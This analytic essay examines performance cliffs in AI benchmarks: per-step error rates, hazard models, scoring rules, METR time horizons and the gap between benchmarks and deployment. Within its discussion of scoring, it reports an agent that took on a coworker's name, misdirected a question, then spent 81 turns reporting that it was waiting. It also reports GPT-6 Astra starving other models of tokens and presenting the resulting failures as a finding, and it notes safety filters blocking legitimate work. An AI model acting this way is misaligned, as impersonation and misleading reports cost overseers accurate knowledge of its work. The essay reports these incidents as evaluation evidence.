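$$\text{relative width} = 2^{1.39/k} - 2^{-1.39/k}$$

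The values for GPT-4o mini are my own calculations from the fitted slopes, each with the other loads held constant.

| Load | What fails | Relative width |
|---|---|---|
| Identical items to count (nine models) | The total | 0.05 to 0.43, median 0.1 |
| Position in a long answer (GPT-4o mini) | A single replacement | About 0.7 |
| Length of the text (GPT-4o mini) | The structure of the answer | About 0.8 |
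| Number of rules (GPT-4o mini) | A single replacement | About 9 |

Counting identical items produces a cliff in most of the models whose width was measured. A longer text or answer produces a slope, with success falling from 80% to 20% as the length roughly doubles. Increasing only the number of rules has a very gradual effect, and the same fall would take nearly 90 times as many rules, far beyond the range of the data. The figure for position is also partly an extrapolation, because the 50% point is at about 12,000 words and the longest text had 10,240.

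A mistake that ruins the whole answer may not always produce a cliff. Losing the structure of a text is such a mistake, yet its relative width is about eight times the median for counting. Part of that difference could be due to the models instead of the load, because the slopes come from one small model from 2024, while the counting widths come from much stronger models from 2025 and 2026.

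## Can small steady errors or strict scoring produce a cliff?

A model that rarely makes mistakes will still fail most tasks that are long enough. Suppose it gets each step right with probability $p$, the steps are independent, and a single mistake spoils the result. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is then

$$S(n) = p^n$$

Setting this equal to a chosen success rate $s$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of steps the model can complete at that rate:

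$$n_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to show how much small gains in per-step accuracy matter. At 99% accuracy per step, the success rate falls to 50% after 69 steps, and at 99.9% it falls to 50% after 693. A test of single steps would show a gain of less than one percentage point, but the model could handle tasks ten times as long.

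For the Tower of Hanoi, a model that gets 99.9% of its moves right would do as follows:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 13% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Doubling the number of moves squares the chance of success, so 60% becomes 36%, then 13%, then 2%. This looks like a cliff on a chart of success against number of disks, even though the model is just as reliable on the last move of the 12-disk puzzle as on the first move of the 5-disk one.

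More reliable models even seem to have sharper cliffs. At any per-move accuracy close to 100%, success falls from 80% to 20% over just under 3 disks. With one mistake per thousand moves, the collapse threshold is 9.4 disks and the relative width is 0.30, while with one mistake per million they are 19.4 disks and 0.15.

### How steep can a constant error rate be?

Counting moves instead of disks removes this illusion and provides a way to check for a constant error rate. Success falls to 80% at $\ln 0.8 / \ln p$ steps and to 20% at $\ln 0.2 / \ln p$ steps, so

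$$\frac{n_{0.2}}{n_{0.8}} = \frac{\ln 0.2}{\ln 0.8} \approx 7.2$$

The accuracy $p$ cancels out, so whether a model errs once in a hundred steps or once in a million, its success rate takes 7.2 times as many steps to fall to 20% as to fall to 80%, and the relative width is 2. If the fall is much narrower than that, the error rate must be rising with length.

The decline is even more gradual if the constant error rate varies between problems, because the problems with low error rates stretch out the end of the curve. The fall then spans more than a 7.2-fold increase in steps. A steady chance of recovering from errors also makes the decline more gradual.

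Success rates in the counting test fall far too steeply for a constant error rate to explain. Claude Fable 5 has a limit of 317 letters. With a constant error rate, its success rate would fall from 80% at 102 letters to 20% at 736, a gap of 634 letters. The measured fall from 80% to 20% took only 32 letters. Even the most gradual decline in the test took only a 1.4-fold increase in length.

This rules out the simplest explanation of the counting limit, that a model has a small fixed chance of miscounting each letter. Errors may still accumulate, but their rate must rise quickly near the limit. For success to fall from 80% to 20% while the row grows by a tenth, the average risk of error per letter must rise about 6.5-fold. A risk proportional to length, as in the lookup explanation for shuffled chains, would rise by only a tenth.

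Pushkin and Abbé found a similar drop in Checker Jumping, where o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% at 143 moves to 16% at 168. A constant error rate per move would have given 72% at 168. A few positions that the model usually gets wrong could explain the drop, since one of them is enough to make it fail a puzzle, however reliable it is elsewhere.

The same check is inconclusive for Apple's Tower of Hanoi results. If DeepSeek-R1 solved half of the 7-disk puzzles, a constant error rate predicts that it would solve 25% with 8 disks and 6% with 9. Shojaee and colleagues found similar results, 18.2% and near zero. If it solved three quarters of the 7-disk puzzles, the prediction for 8 disks is 56%, and the actual drop is much too steep for a constant error rate to explain. With at most 25 attempts at each size, the data can't reliably separate these cases.

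### Where does the first error occur?

The position of the first error reveals more than a pass or a fail. The hazard at a given step is the probability that the first error occurs there, if none has occurred before it. With a constant hazard of $1-p$, the first error occurs at step $t$ with probability

$$p^{\,t-1}(1-p)$$

This formula doesn't depend on the size of the puzzle, so a model should make its first error at about the same move whether the puzzle has 8 disks or 12. The only difference is that an 8-disk solution ends after 255 moves, so its first error can't come later than that.

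Shojaee and colleagues report that models typically made their first error around move 50 with 8 disks and around move 100 with 10. With 12 disks, models sometimes failed before move 50. Shojaee and colleagues see these early failures as a sign that the models apply their strategy inconsistently, since the same models could get through more than 100 moves with 10 disks.

But a constant error rate per move produces much of this pattern. If half of all first errors come by move 100, the rate is about 0.7% per move, and 29% of runs go wrong within 50 moves at any large puzzle size. Failures before move 50 with 12 disks are therefore not unusual. With 8 disks, the cut-off alone lowers the median first error among failed runs from move 100 to about move 77. The reported figure of 50 is lower, but all these positions are approximate, so the gap is weak evidence against a constant rate.

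Shojaee and colleagues also found that reasoning models made their first error later on average, but that its position varied more, which they interpret as instability. If the chance of an error is the same at every step, the standard deviation of that position is about as large as its mean, so a later average would come with more variation anyway.

A constant error rate fits the small puzzles less well. With a 0.7% chance of error on each move, a model would solve 81% of 5-disk puzzles and have about a 0.5% chance of solving 25 in a row, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at that size. Its early moves seem to have been more reliable when the whole puzzle was small, perhaps because small puzzles are more common in training data.

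A direct test needs the same steps inside a short task and a long one. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, built one from chains of small calculations. Each step multiplies the previous result by a number from one list and adds a number from another:

$$x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k$$

The 24-step task is the first half of the 48-step task. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, attempted 100 chains eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs (87%) when the task ended there, but in 573 (72%) when it continued to step 48. The drop reappeared in repeats with new chains. In a second model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps.

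The hazard at a step can depend on the length of the whole task. Most of Qwen3-8B's accuracy loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. When Zhao supplied the long lists but asked for only the first 24 results, accuracy hardly recovered. In gpt-oss-20b, the lists accounted for about half of the loss, and asking for more steps also had a clear effect.

The hazard also rose within a single run. If it were constant, the chance of getting through 48 steps would be the square of the chance of getting through 24. Qwen3-8B's measured chance was about 50 percentage points lower than that. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, its error rate fell back to roughly that of a short task. These experiments cover two open models and one kind of calculation, so the size of the effect may differ for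 other models and tasks.

### Does one error lead to more?

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

The experiment used Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy per turn had been constant, it could have been at most 95.5% to produce that fall. The nearly perfect start therefore suggests that accuracy per turn declined along the way.

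A separate measure confirmed this. It counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake isn't counted again. Accuracy still fell as the conversation went on.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Accuracy was also somewhat below its starting level when the history was entirely correct, which suggests that input length is another cause. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the length problem but not self-conditioning.

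Switching on reasoning removed the effect in the Qwen3 models, which were then equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of their earlier answers was wrong. Their written reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so they may have worked out each turn afresh. Deleting older turns from the history helped models without reasoning. Telling models to recheck their total gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up the context window and contained errors of their own.

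Reasoning also let models handle far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the error rate is constant, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The differences between these 2025 models show how much small changes in per-step reliability can affect the number of steps a model can handle.

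Under strict scoring, self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, can't make a performance cliff steeper. The run fails at its first error, so later errors don't change the result. The score depends only on the chance of a first error at each step. Self-conditioning matters when the model has a chance to recover, for example by correcting a slip in its reasoning before it answers.

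*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) makes the same distinction. In its reasoning traces, the error rate was 8.9% after a wrong step and 3.1% after a correct one. Its formula for the chance of finishing without an error uses only the error rates after a correct history. The difference between the two rates may also come partly from harder problems, which would have more errors after both wrong and correct steps. Sinha and colleagues avoided this confound by inserting the errors themselves.

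Clustered errors can let more long runs succeed at the same overall error rate. Suppose ten runs of 100 steps contain ten errors in total, and any error makes a run fail. If each run has one error, all ten fail. If all the errors occur in two runs, the other eight succeed.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, use a similar argument against the idea that language models must fail on long outputs. They propose that most of the risk lies in a small number of key tokens, whose number grows more slowly than the text. For instance, a text of 10,000 tokens with 100 key tokens, each with a 1% error rate, has a 37% chance of being correct. If every token had a 1% error rate, the chance would be practically zero. They assembled this model from other people's findings and didn't fit it to data. The model also doesn't suit a Tower of Hanoi solution, where every move is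 key.

### Do runs either stay sound or derail?

Several studies from 2026 describe failures in which a run goes wrong early and never recovers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, using Claude to annotate them. The median original fault came 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the final failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. None of the responses to a detected problem removed the faulty information.

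Mathematical reasoning shows a similar pattern. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that errors in a 1.5-billion-parameter model often came early, and that the model's later steps then fitted the mistake. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found that first errors were most common at steps 3 to 5 across 14 models. If a so-far correct solution had the same chance of going wrong at every step, first errors would be most common at step 1.

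First errors that occur early don't explain a cliff at the end of a long task. If most of the risk comes early, runs that get past the first steps are likely to finish, and success declines slowly as tasks get longer. But Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, so their results don't show how many runs stay free of errors or whether outcomes divide into two groups.

A run can get much further if it can recover from errors. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or beyond repair. In each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of contamination and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without recovery, about 5% of runs are clean after 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering in each step, about 60% are clean. The rates are invented, but they show why a system that notices and corrects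 its own errors can last much longer than $p^n$ suggests.

### Do AI agents have a half-life?

Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) applies the constant-hazard model to METR's data on AI agents, counting each minute a task would take a skilled human as one step. Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks would succeed a quarter of the time on two-hour tasks and an eighth of the time on three-hour tasks. Its 50% time horizon, here one hour, is then its half-life, by analogy with radioactive decay.

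If the hazard is constant, the longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time, since $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.8$ is 3.1. METR's study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Success on METR's tasks therefore declines more gradually than it would under a constant hazard, whereas in the counting test it falls much more steeply.

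Researchers later interpreted this as a falling hazard. In 2026, Ord concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life after all and that their hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao objects that this confuses changes within a task with differences between tasks.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 100 minutes on the other half. It would succeed on 72% of 10-minute tasks and 25% of 100-minute tasks. The average hazard per minute appears to fall by more than half between those lengths, even though it is constant within each group, because nearly all the successes at 100 minutes come from the easier group. Zhao proves that a curve as gradual as METR's is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or even rises within each task.

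Running each task more than once can help separate these cases. If tasks of the same length were equally hard, the chance that two runs both succeed would be the square of the chance that one does. If an agent always solves some tasks and never solves others, the chance that both runs succeed is the same as the chance that one does. Nguyen and Fithian, whose 2026 analysis Zhao cites, found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were unanimous, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Tasks of similar length evidently differ a lot in difficulty.

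Zhao's analysis of the repeated runs found no evidence that the hazard declines within a task, and for some of the strongest models it suggested that the hazard rises. But this result assumes that the opening of a long task is as hard as a short task, and Zhao's experiments with calculation chains show that this can be false. A half-life conveniently summarizes an agent's average results, but it is little help in predicting where the agent will fail on a particular task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict reliability on them.

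### Can the scoring rule create the drop?

The best-known argument that scoring can produce sudden changes concerns larger models rather than harder tasks. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argued that many apparently sudden gains came from all-or-nothing metrics. If an answer has 20 tokens and a larger model raises per-token accuracy from 90% to 99%, the share of fully correct answers jumps from 12% to 82%. The same improvement looks gradual when each token is scored separately.

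This was an important correction to claims about emergent abilities, but it didn't settle the matter. In 2024, Du and colleagues replied that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's training loss falls below a certain value, even when the metric is continuous. Another reply is that when a user needs the whole answer to be right, the jump from 12% to 82% is a real change in usefulness.

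When performance is plotted against difficulty, strict scoring contributes less to a cliff than this debate may suggest. If a model gets 99% of steps right at every length, partial credit gives a flat 99%, while strict scoring gives a curve that declines with length. The scoring rule causes that entire decline, but the curve still has a relative width of 2. A much steeper drop requires the error rate itself to change with length.

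A small absolute drop in per-part accuracy may be enough to produce a cliff under strict scoring. For answers with 100 parts, a drop from 99.8% to 98.4% per part cuts the share of perfect answers from 82% to 20%. Partial credit, which counts the correct parts, would fall by only 1.4 percentage points, even though the error rate has risen eightfold. If that rise happens over a small increase in difficulty, the model has become much less reliable, and strict scoring makes the change visible.

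A pass mark below 100% can have an even stronger effect, turning a slight decline in the model's accuracy into a steep drop in its pass rate. Suppose an answer has 200 independent parts and passes if at least 90% of them are right. When accuracy per part falls from 92% to 88%, the error rate rises only 1.5-fold, but the pass rate falls from about 88% to about 23%.

Dai and Fan cite Schaeffer and colleagues' warning and fit each counting limit to all the right and wrong answers, without tuning an accuracy threshold. This makes the limit less arbitrary, but each answer is still scored as either exactly right or wrong. With partial credit, the small slips would lose fewer points than the errors of about a hundred, so the collapse would be softer but would not disappear.

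### When is strict scoring the right measure?

Strict scoring is appropriate when one error ruins the result and nobody can correct it in time. An illegal move in the Tower of Hanoi leaves the disks in a position that the remaining moves weren't written for. A payment with one wrong digit is for the wrong amount.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. A score based on the share of acceptable actions could be quite high, even though the agent did none of the work and left the account under the wrong name.

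Retrying doesn't always repair the damage either. In a 2026 benchmark that Wang and colleagues cite, a system that simply retried after losing a confirmation message repeated the original action in 53% of trials, which would charge a customer twice if the action were a payment.

Strict scoring is too harsh when the system can find and undo its mistakes before they matter. A programmer's first draft may contain ten errors that the tests catch within a minute. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of task accuracy ignores such corrections. For such work, it is fairer to score the final result, after the system has had its usual chance to check and repair it. The position of the first uncorrected error is still worth recording, because it shows whether the hazard was rising.

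### What if harder questions are a different kind of question?

No change in the scoring rule can fix a test that changes the task halfway along the axis. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, the impossible premises behind the drop at level 5 belong to a group of questions that nobody can answer, where the right response is to refuse or point out the problem. The five levels in this group are five different reasons why a question has no answer:

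| Level | Why the question has no answer | Correct responses across the four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Essential information is missing | 92–95% |
| 2 | The evidence is fabricated | 78–90% |
| 3 | Nobody can know the value yet | 36–74% |
| 4 | It is about something that doesn't exist | 33–67% |
| 5 | The premise is impossible | 7–8% in three models, 47% in the fourth |

The study acknowledges that these levels are categories, not increasing amounts of the same thing. Microsoft's phi4-mini, the weakest of the four models on unaltered questions, did best by far at level 5, which would be odd if the levels measured difficulty. The scoring also differs, because at level 5 another language model grades the response on a four-point scale, while for the other groups the model has to give the right number.

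The results look very different when each kind of alteration is plotted separately. o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed above 80% of their original accuracy at every level of rewording, typing errors, changed formatting, irrelevant sentences and added padding. Apart from the unanswerable questions, they fell below 80% only at the highest level of conflicting instructions, where the added text imitates an administrator's command.

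## What does a smooth benchmark curve hide from someone deciding on deployment?

Scoring rules and test design can make a gradual decline look abrupt. Averaging can do the opposite and make a set of abrupt drops look gradual. Suppose a benchmark contains ten families of tasks on a common scale of difficulty. A model solves every task in the first family up to difficulty 5 and none beyond it. Its limit is 10 in the second family, 15 in the third, and so on up to 50 in the tenth.

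| Difficulty | Average of all ten families | Family with a limit of 20 | Family with a limit of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| 21 | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 40 | 30% | 0% | 100% |
| 50 | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| 51 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Between difficulties 20 and 21, the average drops from 70% to 60%, but for someone whose work belongs to the family with a limit of 20, the model goes from complete success to complete failure. Each family collapses in a single step like this, while the average takes about 30 steps of difficulty to fall from 80% to 20%. The average's collapse threshold is also near 30, so its relative width is about 1.

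The average at any difficulty is the share of families whose limits lie at or above it. Its slope therefore depends on how widely the limits are spread and doesn't show how steeply performance falls within a family. The average would be the same if all ten families declined slowly together, each going from 70% to 60% at that point. Telling the two cases apart requires separate results for each family. Utsho and colleagues found that success fell most steeply between levels 3 and 4, but they averaged over nine puzzles and six models, so this finding doesn't show how steeply any one model's success fell on any one puzzle.

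### What if the work is harder than the benchmark?

A single benchmark score also averages over difficulty. If $S(d)$ is the model's success rate at difficulty $d$, and $w_d$ is the share of the benchmark's items at that difficulty, then

$$\text{score} = \sum_d w_d \, S(d)$$

The benchmark's designers choose the shares $w_d$. The mix of problems in deployment is different, with shares $v_d$, and the system's success rate there is the same sum with $v_d$ in place of $w_d$.

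Suppose a model solves 95% of problems up to its collapse threshold and 5% of those beyond it. The benchmark places 10% of its items beyond the threshold, while 40% of the problems in deployment lie there:

- Benchmark: 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%
- Deployment: 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%

The failure rate nearly triples, from 14% to 41%, without any change in the model. In general, the gap between the two figures is

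$$\sum_d (w_d - v_d)\, S(d)$$

Here 30% of the work moves from the easy side of the threshold to the hard side, where the success rate is 90 points lower, so the overall success rate falls by 27 points (30% of 90).

The same arithmetic can make two very different improvements look alike. Suppose the developer offers two updates. Update A increases the share of problems solved below the old threshold from 95% to 99%. Update B raises the threshold so that half of the problems previously beyond it now fall below it.

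| Version | Benchmark | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.0% | 59.0% |
| Update A | 89.6% | 61.4% |
| Update B | 90.5% | 77.0% |

Less than one point separates the updates on the benchmark, compared with almost 16 points in deployment.

If the publisher reports results at each level of difficulty, a user can recalculate the overall score, weighting each level by its share of their own problems. To do this, the user needs to estimate how hard their problems are, and the benchmark must contain problems at least that hard. PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most 5 blocks, so reweighting their results could not predict performance with 50.

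### How hard are real problems?

Rameshkumar and colleagues made this kind of comparison for their tests of graph search and proof planning. They measured the lookahead between pairs of nodes in large real graphs, including ogbl-wikikg2, a graph of facts from the public database Wikidata. For proof planning, they counted the lines in each of the mathematical proofs in the NaturalProofs collection.

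| Task | Lookahead at which accuracy collapses | Position in real data |
|---|---|---|
| Graph search | About 100 to 200 | 100 is at the 99th percentile in ogbl-wikikg2 and in a pool of 24 other graph datasets |
| Proof planning | About 16 to 32 | 16 lines is the 50th percentile of proof lengths in NaturalProofs, and 32 lines is the 75th |

On these figures, about 1% of the node pairs lie beyond the models' limit, compared with between a quarter and a half of the proofs, so an average over both tasks would not describe either one.

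The 1% gives every pair of nodes equal weight, but people don't ask about pairs at random, so it doesn't predict how often a deployed system would fail. One example from Rameshkumar and colleagues is the question of how many asteroids were found between two named ones, which takes 177 steps to answer in a database drawn from Wikidata. If a service handled questions like that, most of them would fall in the top 1%.

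Branching and graph size also make the task harder, in addition to lookahead. Accuracy collapsed sooner when the start node had more branches. In the real data, 7 branches is only the 75th percentile, and some datasets have nodes with thousands. The test graphs also fit into a prompt, whereas ConceptNet, a network of everyday concepts, is so large that its lookaheads were computed from a sample of 2 million starting nodes. A model working with ConceptNet would first have to find the relevant part of it.

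### Is proof length a fair stand-in for lookahead?

The figure for proofs assumes that the lookahead equals the number of lines. Rameshkumar and colleagues argue that a proof has infinitely many valid next steps at many points. From $x = y$, for instance, one can conclude $xz = yz$ for any $z$. Some wrong path will therefore almost always be at least as long as the right one, so a search can't rule it out before reaching the goal. On this view, choosing the first step of a 30-step proof requires looking 30 steps ahead.

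The argument holds for a blind search, but it applies to short proofs as well as long ones. With infinitely many next steps, a blind search would never finish its first round, so it couldn't reliably find a proof of any length. Mathematicians and models have to guess which steps are promising, and the quality of those guesses may matter more than the length of the proof. Many lines of a real proof, such as those that write out a definition, also leave little choice. A run of such lines resembles the chains in the same study, which have a lookahead of 1 however long they are.

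Proof length is probably closer to an upper limit on lookahead. If so, the comparison overstates the share of proofs that are too hard. But it could also understate that share, because one line of a written proof can contain several deductions.

In a more direct experiment, Rameshkumar and colleagues took real proofs of different lengths and changed one line in each, for example by reversing an inequality. The models had to decide whether the proof was correct and, if not, identify the wrong line. Accuracy dropped abruptly as the proofs got longer, which suggests that length matters whether or not it equals lookahead. But checking a proof is different from planning one, and a longer proof has more lines that could be wrong. The models also got some unaltered proofs wrong, partly because the dataset is noisy. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentiles may be quite different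 for a current model.

### How does METR's time horizon work?

METR's time horizon uses human working time as the difficulty axis for very different tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals attempt most of them, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of the task. An AI agent then attempts each task in six independent runs. METR fits a curve to the results for each agent:

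$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task length, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted parameters. Setting $p$ to 50% gives the 50% horizon, $2^{\alpha/\beta}$, and setting it to 80% gives the shorter 80% horizon.

In METR's 2025 study, 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter of 50% horizons. The fitted curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, so the success rate falls to 20% at four to six times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 2 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 20 to 30 minutes and 20% of the time on tasks of 8 to 12 hours. That is a relative width of about 4 to 6, compared with a median of 0.1 for counting letters.

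The newest figures, from November 2026, are in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

### What can a user learn from a 27-hour horizon?

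A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish much faster, so the figure doesn't mean that an agent can work alone for 27 hours. The even chance of success is an average across tasks, and the odds on a single 27-hour task can be much better or worse. METR tested a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

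Mixing different tasks makes the slope gentler, as with the ten families. Someone who needs the same two-hour job done every day is more likely to see the model succeed every time or fail every time than succeed about half the time.

Many users also need success rates far above 50% or 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Extending the fitted curve with the slopes from 2025 gives a 99% horizon 100 to 380 times shorter than the 50% horizon. For an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that is between 4 and 16 minutes.

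*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives one reason this extrapolation is unreliable. The paper reanalyses METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, using a flexible curve to relate the time a task takes humans to its difficulty for AI. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The estimated 99% horizon falls in the range where human time is least informative about difficulty.

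Outside software, the time a task takes people can be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to extend the method to video understanding, where human time and AI success had little correlation, and a 2026 study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. Its tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The agents it tested did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole.

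In an example from METR's November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A long time horizon on checkable tasks would not have helped predict that result.

The long end of the scale has had little data. In the version of the test that METR (2026) released in January, 31 of the 228 tasks took 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of those. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as people differ from each other. That would put a 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

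### Can two models tie and still differ at work?

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmark results into one score. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tied at the top. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested both on tasks from Epoch's own work, and people graded the results against the standard for employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the standard on any task.

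Breaking the index down by subject makes a 17-point gap between tied models less surprising. Lee did this for the two models' predecessors in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall, 166 to 164, but trailed it on software engineering, 164 to 167.

A different mix of tasks can even reverse the models' order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, used 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some of the work, so the difference doesn't come from ability alone. These comparisons are between kinds of work, not levels of difficulty, so they aren't evidence of cliffs. But a weighted sum combines kinds of work in the same way as levels of difficulty, and a company whose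 work resembles Epoch's has good reason to give Epoch's test more weight than the index.

Even an average over suitable tasks can mislead if it counts partly finished work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same test, the two leading models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every output. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

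### How often does a model succeed every time?

Benchmarks also average over attempts. If 97% of a model's answers are correct, the model might have a 3% chance of failing any question on each attempt, or it might fail the same 3% of questions every time. With four attempts at each question, it would get all four right on 89% of the questions in the first case and 97% in the second.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured this kind of consistency in 18 models. Its 544 prompts are easy for people and come in families of four closely related versions. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

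The top five models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and succeeded at least once in every family of four prompts. On average, they succeeded consistently on all four prompts in 85.8% of families, with individual models ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, so they were unreliable on about one family in seven. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families with at least one success and the share with consistent success ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

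Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than on text. Someone who works only with text would probably see fewer failures than the 85.8% figure implies.

The exam also overstates how often models fail on simple questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a starting prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. This selection matters less when comparing scores on single attempts with scores on whole families, because both come from the same prompts.

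"Humanity's First Exam" has no difficulty axis, so its results don't show cliffs, but its two ways of counting success can give very different scores near a cliff. At the collapse threshold, where the model fails half the time, at least one of four independent attempts succeeds 94% of the time, and all four succeed 6% of the time. A benchmark that gives credit for any success in several attempts can therefore report a high score at that difficulty.

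### When is an average enough?

Averages make it easy to rank many models because an index can use existing results, whereas Epoch had to grade its own tasks by hand. A broad average is a reasonable basis for a shortlist, provided the user doesn't read much into small differences.

Smooth trends have also been useful for forecasting. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that the long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours. She settled on 24, with a middle 60% range of 15 to 40. By March this seemed much too low, because METR had already estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. But the uncertainty range for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the January forecast, although it comes from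 a new set of tasks.

The trend is also more robust than the individual points. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each system's general ability without converting it into hours, and their rescaled estimates were almost identical to METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of overall progress even where its labels in hours are misleading.

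If limits keep rising, a user may not need to know exactly where today's limit is. A limit that doubles every 3.6 months rises about tenfold in a year. For example, Epoch has already removed making basic charts from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Not every kind of task improves at the pace of the average, however. The counting limits in Dai and Fan's test rose far more slowly, and some newer models did worse than older ones. A smooth trend can also consist of many tasks that each switch from failure to success with a single release. The trend then predicts roughly how many tasks will switch in a year, but not which ones.

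The formula for the gap between benchmark and deployment implies that a score carries over if both have the same mix of difficulties, or if the model does equally well at every difficulty found in either. The second condition holds if all the deployment work lies well below the collapse threshold and the benchmark has no items beyond it.

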